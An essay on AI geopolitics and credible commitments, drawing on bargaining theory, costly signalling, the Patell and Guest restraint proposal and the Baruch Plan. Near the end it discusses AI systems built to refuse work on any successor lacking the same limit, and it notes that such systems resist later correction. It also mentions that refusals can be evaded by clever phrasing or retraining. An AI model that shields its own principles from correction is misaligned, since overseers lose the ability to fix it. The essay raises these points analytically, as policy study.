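# How AI projects and states can gain strategic position through credible commitments and demonstrations

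## Why promises and demonstrations can shift power, and why they are hard to believe

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for technical leadership and for strategic position, the ability to get the outcomes they want from rivals, allies and governments. For a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time), such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a good position means time to finish its work before a competitor overtakes it or a regulator stops it, access to chips and customers, and a government that consults it before writing rules. For a state, it means that allies adopt its technology, rivals sign agreements it can accept and, above all, nobody attacks it.

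An actor can improve its position through coercion, which makes resistance more painful for the other side or less likely to succeed. Examples include threats of force, sabotage of a rival's data centres, and export controls that deny a rival advanced chips. But an actor can also persuade others by changing what they believe about the world or about its abilities, reassure them about what it will do with those abilities, or offer them something they want in return for cooperation.

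Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence, makes a similar distinction in his chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. A state that wants to stop rivals from attacking its AI industry can protect its facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure and reward the rivals. Protection costs money up front, and attackers can look for any remaining weak points. Threatening retaliation does little to deter saboteurs who expect nobody to trace the sabotage to them. These weaknesses are a practical reason to take promises and inducements seriously.

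Coercion also depends on being believed. A government that threatens to wreck a data centre unless work there stops must convince the owner both that it will strike if the work continues and that it will not strike once the work has stopped.

Promises and demonstrations can shift power without adding any weapons because governments act on what they expect. Mueller argues that the speed of AI progress matters less for stability than what decision-makers believe about it. People with a reason to lie also know this, which makes promises and demonstrations hard to believe.

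### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes go to war. War destroys lives and property, so two states would both do better to agree beforehand on whatever outcome a war would produce. Fearon finds two explanations convincing: private information and commitment problems.

Private information is what a government knows about its own strength and determination that its rival cannot see. Each government has a reason to misrepresent this information, so even an honest one may struggle to be believed. Early in 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If the Russians had accepted that estimate,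 they might have compromised. But they had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the strength of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Anyone who wants to show off a powerful AI system faces a similar problem, because a bare claim convinces few people and a full proof may show rivals the method or how to defend against it.

In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side will later have reason to break it. This can happen even when both sides understand each other perfectly, as the two states do in Fearon's model.

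In a simplified example with invented numbers, two states dispute a prize worth 100, and one of them, the leader, is about to pull far ahead in AI. Today the weaker side has a 40% chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10. A war today is therefore worth 30 to the weaker side (40 less 10) and 50 to the leader (60 less 10). Tomorrow the leader's new systems will cut the weaker side's chance to 15%, which makes war worth only 5 to the weaker side. The leader could then leave it 5, keep 95, and face no resistance.

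The leader sees the danger of an attack today and offers a deal: hold off, and you will get 35 tomorrow. Both sides would gain. The weaker side would get 35 instead of 30, and the leader 65 instead of 50. But when tomorrow comes, the leader can hand over 5 rather than 35 and pocket the other 30. The weaker side can work this out in advance. It ignores the promise, compares 30 from attacking with 5 from waiting, and attacks. *The promise holds only if breaking it would cost the leader more than 30.*

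The weaker side does not need to be certain that the leader will keep its word. If it puts the probability at q, waiting is worth 35q + 5(1 − q), which exceeds 30 when q is above five in six. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever made it. It has to raise their confidence above a threshold like this.

In a preventive attack, the weaker side strikes now because it fears its rival will be too strong later. Fearon stresses that the attacker fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not expect an invasion.

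Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most a leader can credibly promise. The figure of 5 assumes that the leader drives the hardest possible bargain, but even a more generous leader could credibly offer at most 25. War tomorrow is worth 75 to the leader (85 less 10), and nobody will believe an offer that leaves it with less than that. The other side would therefore reject the offer, because it could get 30 by fighting now. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what peace leaves over once each side has received what it could get by fighting. Here the leader's value for war rises by 25, from 50 to 75, while the surplus is only 20 (100 less 50 less 30).

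Even a moderate shift in power can lead to war. Powell also considers states that divide a stream of benefits year after year. Let Δ be the rise in one side's chance of victory and d the share of the benefits that war would destroy. If the states care enough about the future, the declining side fights whenever Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, a rise of twelve percentage points is enough.

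It is less clear how often governments reason this way. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon, who quotes him, is more cautious. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growth, and Russia could not have credibly promised to show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But the Germans also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so their fear probably made them more willing to gamble but did not cause the war by itself.

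Views on AI vary similarly. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes to the period before one state develops superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and finds a significant risk of war, mostly from the commitment problem. Mueller points out that China's leaders might have no interest in a preventive attack. They might be content to let American firms develop the technology first, expecting China to make better use of it.

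Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give away part of what makes it strong, if it can, because a smaller lead gives others less reason to attack it. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its neighbours gain some too, in this way.

Giving away a source of strength has its own commitment problem, though. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the stronger position to demand more. Advanced chips and AI models are more like those islands than like money, because whoever receives them can bargain harder next time. In Powell's model, war comes when a single concession greatly changes the odds of victory, but states do not fight when they can concede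 in small steps that each change the odds only slightly.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Simply explaining one's good intentions may not change what a rival does. Political scientists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, and Fearon adds such statements to a simple model of a crisis in the appendix to his 1995 article. State A must make a demand without knowing how much a war would hurt state B, and B can say anything it likes beforehand. As long as A does not pick its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. If some statement led A to demand less, B would make it no matter how much a war would hurt it, so A would learn nothing from the statement and ignore it.

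A costly signal is an action that conveys an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would be less willing to bear its cost. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that this distinction combines two separate questions, and that separating them gives four kinds of cost. The first question is whether the actor incurs the cost now or later, and the second is whether the cost depends on the actor's later actions.

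| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | Does the bill depend on keeping its word? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A government signs a public defence treaty and would lose its reputation by deserting the ally |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A state builds a nuclear base on an ally's soil |
| Installment cost | Later | No | The same state has to guard and staff the base every year |
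| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A tenant pays a deposit and gets it back by leaving the flat in good order |

Quek estimates that a NATO base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year. His examples of reducible costs involve threats rather than promises. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but suffers less if it goes to war, and a person who has already packed their bags is easier to believe when they threaten to move out.

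Only some of these costs reduce the gap of 30 in the example. Suppose the leader spends 40 on a goodwill gesture today, or commits to spending 40 tomorrow whether or not it keeps its promise. A rival may learn something from this about what sort of leader it faces, but the leader still gains 30 by breaking its promise. Now suppose the leader places a deposit of 31 with a trustee who returns it only if the leader keeps its word. Breaking the promise would now leave the leader 1 worse off. A public pledge has the same effect if breaking it would lose the leader 31 in trade, allies or votes. It is hard to find a penalty that large which will still matter to the leader tomorrow, when it is much stronger.

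People respond to costly signals roughly as they do in the models, with some exceptions. In December 2017 Quek showed 1,707 American adults a dispute in which an imaginary Country X threatens war over territory. With tied-hands, sunk and installment costs, a high-cost signal made the threat more believable, but a low-cost signal did no better than a free one. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested tied-hands and sunk-cost signals on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and found that both affected how they judged a state's resolve. In an earlier game experiment by Quek, players with more resolve sank costs more often, but their opponents were no more likely to give way. These studies all concern threats to fight, and it is uncertain how well their results apply to promises *not*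 to fight.

Scholars disagree about whether states actually tie their hands. The economist Thomas Schelling, who brought game theory into the study of foreign policy in the 1950s, thought they did so routinely. His examples included alliance treaties and the small American garrison in West Berlin, where the deaths of American soldiers would have forced the United States to intervene. Reiter (2025) examines the main crises of the Cold War in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* and concludes that leaders kept the option of backing out, because they feared fighting the wrong war more than losing some credibility. This argument applies only partly to a promise not to attack, which cannot draw anyone into a war in the same way. But a state or company that ties its hands over AI gives up the freedom to respond if a rival cheats, so we should expect some of the same reluctance.

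### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

The leader in the example becomes overwhelmingly strong overnight, but experts disagree about whether AI could make that happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) (Pimpale, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*). It means a lead so large that its holder can secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest (2026) think it is far from clear that such a lead is possible, even though their paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, proposes ways for the United States to show that it would not use one to destroy its rivals.

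Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that the leader would need either a first strike that removes the other side's ability to fire back or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can test the whole operation under real conditions. The target can also add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, where no missile shield would stop them. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it fairly secure against invasion. Fearon allows that an AI that could control enemy leaders' minds would change things, but he regards mass mind control as fanciful.

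Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could undermine the near-certainty of retaliation that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts two views. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike, while Edward Geist replies that AI may improve military deception and so make hidden weapons harder to find. In Rodriguez (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two interviewees think deterrence will probably survive, but add that if it did not, one state could dominate its adversaries in a way no other state could.

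Pimpale notes that if AI systems improve over months or years rather than days, several projects may advance side by side without any of them gaining a massive lead.

Fearon's argument seems stronger as long as nuclear states keep adapting, because hiding and duplicating weapons is easier than finding them all. But his argument is about conquering a nuclear power, and he accepts that a lead in AI could matter a good deal against a state without nuclear weapons or in a fight over marginal territory.

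The commitment problem depends on what the rival believes, and a false belief can start a war as well as a true one. Doubt about the leader's future power can also help the leader. Suppose the weaker side sees only an even chance that the leader will ever be able to cut the weaker side's share to 5, and expects 35 otherwise. It now needs to think the promise has a two-in-three chance of holding, down from five in six.

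### Five ways to change the sum

AI companies and states have five main ways to gain position without threats, which act on different parts of the calculation. A non-aggression promise works if the leader can make breaking the promise more damaging to itself. Benefit-sharing, which gives others access to AI, computing power, technology or profits, can provide part of the 35 today, without requiring the rival to trust anyone. Defensive technology improves the rival's prospects in a war tomorrow, so the leader could no longer leave it only 5.

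A capability demonstration reveals private information, but it can backfire. When a rival learns how far ahead the leader is, it also learns how little it may get later. Persuasion about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, changes how much winning the race appears to be worth. If the winner may lose control of what it has built, winning is worth less than 100.

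## A proposal that the United States show it would not use AI to destroy its rivals

The United States could reduce the risk of a preventive attack by convincing its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest, who proposed this in February 2026, call it a strategy of restraint. The United States would give up "trampling", their term for threatening the survival of other states, even if AI gave it the power to do so. It would still be free to outgrow and out-innovate everyone else.

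Patell and Guest argue that this would serve the United States' own interests, though some Americans might see it as a favour to an adversary. They reason that a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States had a good chance of winning. At some points in the Cold War, the United States arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

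Asking the government for this promise is reasonable even though private companies are building the systems. The American military already buys from these companies, and its awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign governments may also see little difference between AI companies and the American state. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company that shows off a new model may therefore create fears that only its government can calm.

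### How power could undo a sincere promise

A state on its way to a decisive strategic advantage has two special problems in getting others to believe it. Patell and Guest call them power shift and type shift.

The problem of power shift is that the promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger than it is today, and a penalty that looks frightening now may look trivial then. A trillion-dollar fine would hurt the American government today, but it might not if AI had multiplied the country's economy several times over. Evidence of good behaviour also loses value, because the United States behaves as it does today partly under pressure from other states.

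Type shift is a change in a state's intentions. In signalling theory, a state's "type" is a hidden characteristic, in this case how much it would want to use its advantage to dominate others. A state's type can change when a government loses an election or a leader changes their mind, though the standard models assume it is fixed. A rival may also suspect that the temptation to dominate will grow as domination becomes easier to achieve. No official has ever held that much power, so no one's record can show how they would use it.

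### Which costs could hold a dominant state to its word

Patell and Guest test the four kinds of costly signal in a set of small models adapted from Fearon and Powell. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and State B cannot tell which. A chooses how costly a signal to send, and B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A acquires a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it against B. Using it is worth an extra V_D to an aggressive state and nothing extra to a restrained one.

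In the earlier example, the leader has promised its rival 35 out of a prize of 100. The leader gets 65 if it keeps the promise, 95 if it breaks it, and 50 if the rival attacks today, so V_D is 30. The table applies the four models' rules to these invented numbers and shows what an aggressive leader would get with a signal that costs 40.

| Signal | Leader keeps its word | Leader breaks its word | Rival attacks today |
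| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65 | 95 | 50 |
| Sunk cost | 25 | 55 | 10 |
| Installment cost | 25 | 55 | 50 |
| Tying hands | 65 | 55 | 50 |
| Reducible cost | 65 | 55 | 10 |

Sunk and installment costs do not change the aggressive leader's gain of 30 from cheating, so they could help only by revealing which kind of leader the rival faces. They cannot do this, because an aggressive leader would accept any cost that a restrained leader would. Suppose that a sunk cost would persuade the rival not to attack. A restrained leader expects 65 from peace and 50 from war, so it would accept a cost of up to 15. An aggressive leader expects to end up with 95, so it would accept up to 45. Both would accept a cost of 10, only the aggressive leader would accept 40, and neither would accept more than 45.

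When a state threatens to fight for a piece of territory, high spending to back the threat is a good sign of resolve, because states that care more about the territory will spend more to show it. Spending is a less reliable sign that a state will keep a promise of restraint, since the state that most wants to avoid a war today may be the one with the most to gain from waiting.

An installment cost has the same flaw, because an aggressive leader can cover the later payments with what it gains from aggression. Patell and Guest allow one small exception for sunk costs. Voters who have watched their government spend heavily on a promise may be angrier if it breaks that promise, which would add a tied-hands cost.

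Tying hands and reducible costs do change the leader's choice. In both models, the leader keeps the promise if the penalty is at least V_D. The promise does not show whether a leader is good or bad, because both kinds would make it and keep it. It could show this only if an aggressive leader hated leaving its advantage unused so much that it would rather fight today, and if the penalty were larger (at least 45 in the example, rather than 30).

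The arithmetic for these two signals is nearly the same, but reducible costs have an advantage in practice. A public promise binds only if voters or foreign governments later choose to punish whoever breaks it, whereas someone else already holds the money from a deposit. The leader does take a risk, because in the model it loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway.

A shift in power threatens both. If AI made the prize ten times as valuable, the gain from cheating would rise from 30 to 300, and a penalty of 40 would no longer deter it.

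Patell and Guest also use a model to argue that type shift can undo a tied-hands promise, because a restrained government may turn aggressive after its rival has decided to wait. This seems too pessimistic where the penalty is large enough, since a penalty of at least V_D stops an aggressive government whether it was always aggressive or became so later. Type shift undermines a promise when the promise depends on the leader's good character, or when a later government wants domination more than those who set the penalty expected.

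### Would anyone punish a broken promise?

Political scientists call the penalties leaders face for breaking their word "audience costs". Patell and Guest doubt that these would be large enough to hold the United States to its promise. American voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gains from it. Foreign governments punish cheats by refusing to make future deals with them, but a dominant state may not need those deals. Patell and Guest still see some penalty for breaking the promise, since a government might prefer being admired and rich to ruling the world as a tyrant.

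The evidence on voters is mixed. Levy, McKoy and colleagues found in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that Americans disapproved more of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it than of one who had made no such promise. Takei and Paolino later tried to replicate this result and could not.

To show that foreign audiences might help, Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025). In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future dispute between China and Japan in which one of the two announces a massive military build-up. Some also read that the build-up went against that country's earlier commitment to peace. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments, from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely).

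News of the broken commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points and the share of people likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share likely to believe Japan fell by five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Takei had expected this difference because people tend to excuse an ally for behaviour they would condemn in a rival.

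The experiment shows that outsiders notice when a state breaks a promise of peace, even a vague one made to someone else. But the state mostly just lost credibility. Takei also asked about support for the new policy, willingness to work with the government, trust in the government, and trust in the country's citizens. Across these four measures for China and Japan, only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant drop, and China was not penalized more than Japan.

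This is weak support for a promise of restraint. A state that broke its promise mainly lost the ability to make believable promises later, and a state with overwhelming power would need that ability less than any other. If people in allied countries judge the United States as Americans judged Japan, the allies it would least like to lose will also be the quickest to forgive it for breaking its promise.

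Audience costs can reassure a rival only if the rival expects them. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* reports a survey experiment in which 1,404 Americans considered threats from a foreign leader. They expected the leader's own public to punish a retreat, as much in dictatorships as in democracies. If the same is true of promises, China could bind itself to a promise about as well as the United States could.

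### Measures the United States could take soon

Patell and Guest do not think that any single measure would be enough, so they propose a package of small ones.

Diplomacy is the option that requires the least sacrifice. Regular meetings give a rival some evidence of what American officials want, and give those officials a chance to learn whether the rival believes them. Meetings can also draw attention to uses of AI that would benefit both sides, such as work on disease. A single private assurance is weak evidence, because an insincere government could give the same one. But a government that repeats it year after year, through changes of leader, gives its rival some evidence that the government's intentions have not shifted. The United States may not learn that its assurances have failed until a rival is already attacking.

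The United States could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. It has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. A model trained on such a specification would be less likely to help with an operation that violated another country's sovereignty. However, training does not always produce the behaviour developers want, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can train the refusal away with little compute.

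Patell and Guest therefore suggest rules for the government's own use of AI. Officials would have to follow a public process to change a specification, audit any model whose safeguards have been removed, and let as few people as possible use it. Each step would make a secret change harder. Money spent on making models follow their specifications would be weaker evidence of American intentions, because developers and governments want obedient models anyway.

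The United States can also reassure rivals through its appointments, for example by choosing a defence secretary who has spent a career arguing for the careful use of force. But a rival may not know the person's record, and cannot be sure that it predicts how they would behave with far more power.

Patell and Guest note that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance easier to believe. Lonergan and Jensen, in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), use "restraint" more broadly, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy at home. They do not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as a threat to American survival. They also point out that the second Trump administration spent its first year carrying out raids overseas and threatening to seize land. Conduct like this would make Patell and Guest's proposal harder to carry out.

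Rivals may worry most about weapons they cannot see. The American military protects its most sensitive technology in Special Access Programs, and the defence secretary can waive normal reporting on some of them, so that only a handful of people in Congress learn the details. Patell and Guest would forbid this waiver for weapons derived from AI. The Pentagon could also declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. But new rules for secret AI weapons suggest that such weapons are coming, which could speed up the race or even provoke the attack the rules are meant to prevent. Patell and Guest think the benefit probably outweighs this risk, because a change in reporting rules is only weak evidence that a decisive weapon exists.

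Finally, Congress could take back some control over the use of force. The Constitution requires Congress to approve a formal war, but presidents have often begun "limited" operations without its approval. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the hostilities within 60 days. Government lawyers have avoided these requirements by arguing that the 2011 air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities" and that the 2018 air strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense.

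Patell and Guest suggest a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. The law would need to cover a first strike with AI, which might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Covert action is another gap, because a president can limit notice to eight senior members of Congress, or act first and report "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning the White House and Congress have disputed. Congress could set a fixed deadline instead. Bills to reform war powers in 2014, 2021 and 2023 all failed.

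These measures address type shift better than power shift. If an attack requires the cooperation of Congress, the Pentagon's lawyers and the people who maintain a model, a change in one leader's intentions is not enough to start it. But none of the measures imposes a penalty nearly as large as the gain from world domination.

### Chips held abroad and automatic penalties

A larger penalty would need stranger arrangements. Patell and Guest describe several, but admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept them today and that it is far from obvious the country should.

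One option is escrow, in which an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. This is a reducible cost, and in principle the deposit could be as large as the rival demanded. But it is hard to decide when to return the deposit, because if the United States knows it will recover it in 2035, it can behave well until then and attack the next day.

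Patell and Guest's most promising answer is to deposit something that its owner can keep using. The United States could put many AI chips in a country it has little control over, and train and run its models on them remotely. It would never need the chips back, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Another answer is to return the deposit a fixed time after American AI passes some threshold. That would protect rivals only for a while, but they could use the time to catch up or negotiate.

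The right size for the deposit is also hard to determine. An amount that Congress would approve today may matter little to the United States if AI makes it immensely rich. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. But a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to recover historical objects, so chips look like the more serious option.

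A dominant United States might take its deposit back by force. To guard against this, the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as the United States attacked anyone. The United States would then have to strike its rival and the holder at the same moment, which is harder than striking one of them.

The other main idea is automatic degradation, in which a mechanism locks or destroys some of the violator's own assets when it detects a first strike. For example, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure. If a participant reported a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, the old sanctions returned unless the Council voted within a set period to keep them lifted, so restoring them did not require a majority.

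A mechanism that wrongly shuts down a country's defences could be disastrous, far worse than sanctions that return by mistake. A rival might fake evidence of an American first strike to trigger it. The designers could add a way to halt the penalty, but a state strong enough to overpower others might be able to use it to escape punishment. The United States could also build new weapons or AI systems that were not connected to the mechanism. That would at least be expensive, and the mechanism might treat the construction as a violation, if anyone could detect it.

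### Making domination technically impossible

A foreclosure guarantee is a step that makes a feared action very difficult or impossible, so that trust matters less. If the United States could not trample its rivals, they would not need to know what it wanted or what it would lose by cheating. Patell and Guest distinguish guarantees about what AI systems are able to do from guarantees about what they are willing to do. The United States might build systems that cannot design devastating new weapons, or systems that can but always refuse. (Weapons that work only in response to an attack would be a guarantee of another kind.)

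Nobody yet knows how to build either kind of system reliably. Dangerous abilities tend to appear as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to remove them on purpose. Models that are supposed to refuse a request often comply when a user phrases it cleverly. Even a system that refused every military task could help invent a material or manufacturing process, which people could then use to make weapons without the system's help. A ban broad enough to prevent this would also rule out much useful research.

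The rival would have to be able to check the guarantee. It would need to know that the American systems it could see had the promised limits, and that nobody had altered them since the last inspection. Such verification is still at an early stage, and the United States would not want inspectors to learn how to build better AI. The rival would also need to know that the United States had no hidden systems, which might require tracking much of the country's computing power.

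AI systems help develop the next generation of AI systems, so a model that would never help trample a foreign country might still help build one that would. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on any successor without the same guarantee, so that later generations would keep the limit.

This would be extremely hard to do, and succeeding could be dangerous. Developers want to be able to correct an AI system that turns out to have the wrong goals, and they would lose some of that ability if the system protected one of its principles against all later changes. The same method could also make a bad principle permanent.

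### How much trust is enough?

A rival may prefer waiting to war even if it isn't certain that the promise will hold. In the example, it waits if it thinks the chance of betrayal, p, is at most one in six.

Patell and Guest reach the same rule in general form. If a rival would lose c in a war and V_B if betrayed, the rival waits when the probability of betrayal, p, is at most c/V_B. In the example, c is 5 (35 minus 30) and V_B is 30 (35 minus 5).

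A threshold of one in six is easier to meet than it sounds, because betrayal requires three things to happen. AI has to make a decisive advantage possible, the United States has to be the country that gets it, and it has to choose to trample its rivals. Suppose Chinese leaders put the first chance at 50% and the second at 60%. They then see a 30% chance that the United States will ever be able to betray them. If they think it would use that power no more than 55% of the time, the overall risk stays below one in six. They might therefore wait even if they thought the United States, given the choice, would be more likely than not to break its word.

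In this situation, a small change in belief can prevent a war. If Chinese leaders think there is a 60% chance that the United States would abuse its power, the overall risk is 18% and they attack. If a few of the near-term measures lower that chance to 50%, the risk is 15% and they wait. A rival that expects to catch up later needs even less reassurance, because the promise only has to hold until then.

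The result depends heavily on what the rival thinks it could lose. If its leaders regard betrayal as the end of their state, and count the loss as 300 rather than 30, they will tolerate at most a one-in-sixty chance of betrayal. Expecting a more destructive war makthe rival more willing to wait. If nuclear retaliation would reduce the value of attacking from 30 to 15, the rival will wait even when the chance of betrayal is two in three.

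The dispute over nuclear deterrence affects how much the United States would have to prove. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon says a war before nuclear weapons was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. If he is right that AI will not change this, a nuclear-armed rival would keep a good deal of bargaining power even after the United States betrayed it. The rival would then have less to fear from waiting and would need less reassurance from the United States.

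### The case for threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reject all promises of this kind in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate all others completely, perhaps even by overcoming nuclear deterrence. With their survival at stake, they write, states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, and American assurances would not reassure Russia, for example.

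Hendrycks and Khoja defend a policy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for AI dominance. They think the threat is realistic because large data centres are hard to hide, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. They hope that mutual vulnerability will push states towards inspections and agreements that each side can enforce.

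Patell and Guest answer in a footnote that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether the United States could deliberately build trust. The complaint is fair but doesn't settle the argument, because Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably fall short against a rival that was sure the United States would be both dominant and hostile. The two sides mostly disagree about whether any government will be that sure. Partial reassurance may be enough for a rival with real doubts, but Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that words will not help if the rival has none.

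Sabotage also depends on promises. A state that gives up its project under threat needs to believe that its rivals will give up theirs, because if they don't, it has only given them the lead. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on verification to provide that assurance, so their approach has some of the same problems as a foreclosure guarantee.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Patell and Guest, by contrast, ask for a promise only from the state that is ahead. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He sees the promises as a base for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

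Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields. If so, neither country will face a single moment when it must strike or submit, and each will have time to see how the other uses its new abilities. He thinks the threat of sabotage would make matters worse. A state that wanted to stop a rival's progress without using nuclear weapons would have to hit hundreds of targets, and it would have no clear point at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact threshold, as American threats to answer a crippling cyberattack seem to have done.

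Mazarr's plan centres on resilience. He wants the United States to disperse, hide and defend its AI facilities so that nobody expects to gain by attacking them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also centres on resilience, and on ways to counter new weapons that use AI. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

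Resilience and reassurance can support each other. If better protection cut the rival's gain from an attack from 30 to 25, the rival would wait at any risk of betrayal up to one in three, twice the earlier figure. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival may see such protection as a drastic escalation, since a state that hides its data centres also takes away everyone else's means of stopping it. If the new defences raised the rival's estimate of the risk of betrayal from 15% to 40%, it would attack, whereas without them it would have waited.

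## The nuclear bargain: sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader can also try to keep rivals out of a race by giving them part of what they want. Since the 1950s, states with nuclear weapons have offered other countries reactors, fuel and training, and under a 1968 treaty, recipients agree not to build a bomb. The United States had proposed a far more ambitious bargain in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused it.

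### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but its scientists expected others to catch up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a plan that consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drew up for the State Department. The consultants thought that inspectors alone could not stop a state from hiding weapons work. They wanted a United Nations body to own the world's uranium and every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries would run their own power stations on fuel from this body. The body would spread its plants around the world so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

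Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the talks, presented a tougher version on 14 June. In his speech, which Atomic Archive reproduces in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how, but only once a system of control was working. Violators would face swift punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect them. One of the new body's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium.

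This order of steps gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to refuse. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that its only bargaining advantage was that the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had. The plan required it to reveal both at the start. The United States could then abandon the plan, keeping both the information and its bombs. The American promise was hard to believe because the stronger side would act last.

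Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have given up its advantage before anyone could check that other countries were keeping the ban.

Inspection was a further obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the United States enough information about Soviet weapons work without seeming to Soviet leaders to threaten their survival. Drawing on cables from Stalin's files, the historian David Holloway reports in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020) that Stalin approved a proposal for international inspectors in November 1946, after the Americans had attacked the Soviet position for leaving them out. But Holloway cautions that Stalin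 may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable, since he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945.

At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, and expected their monopoly to last for years. A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the plan.

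### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

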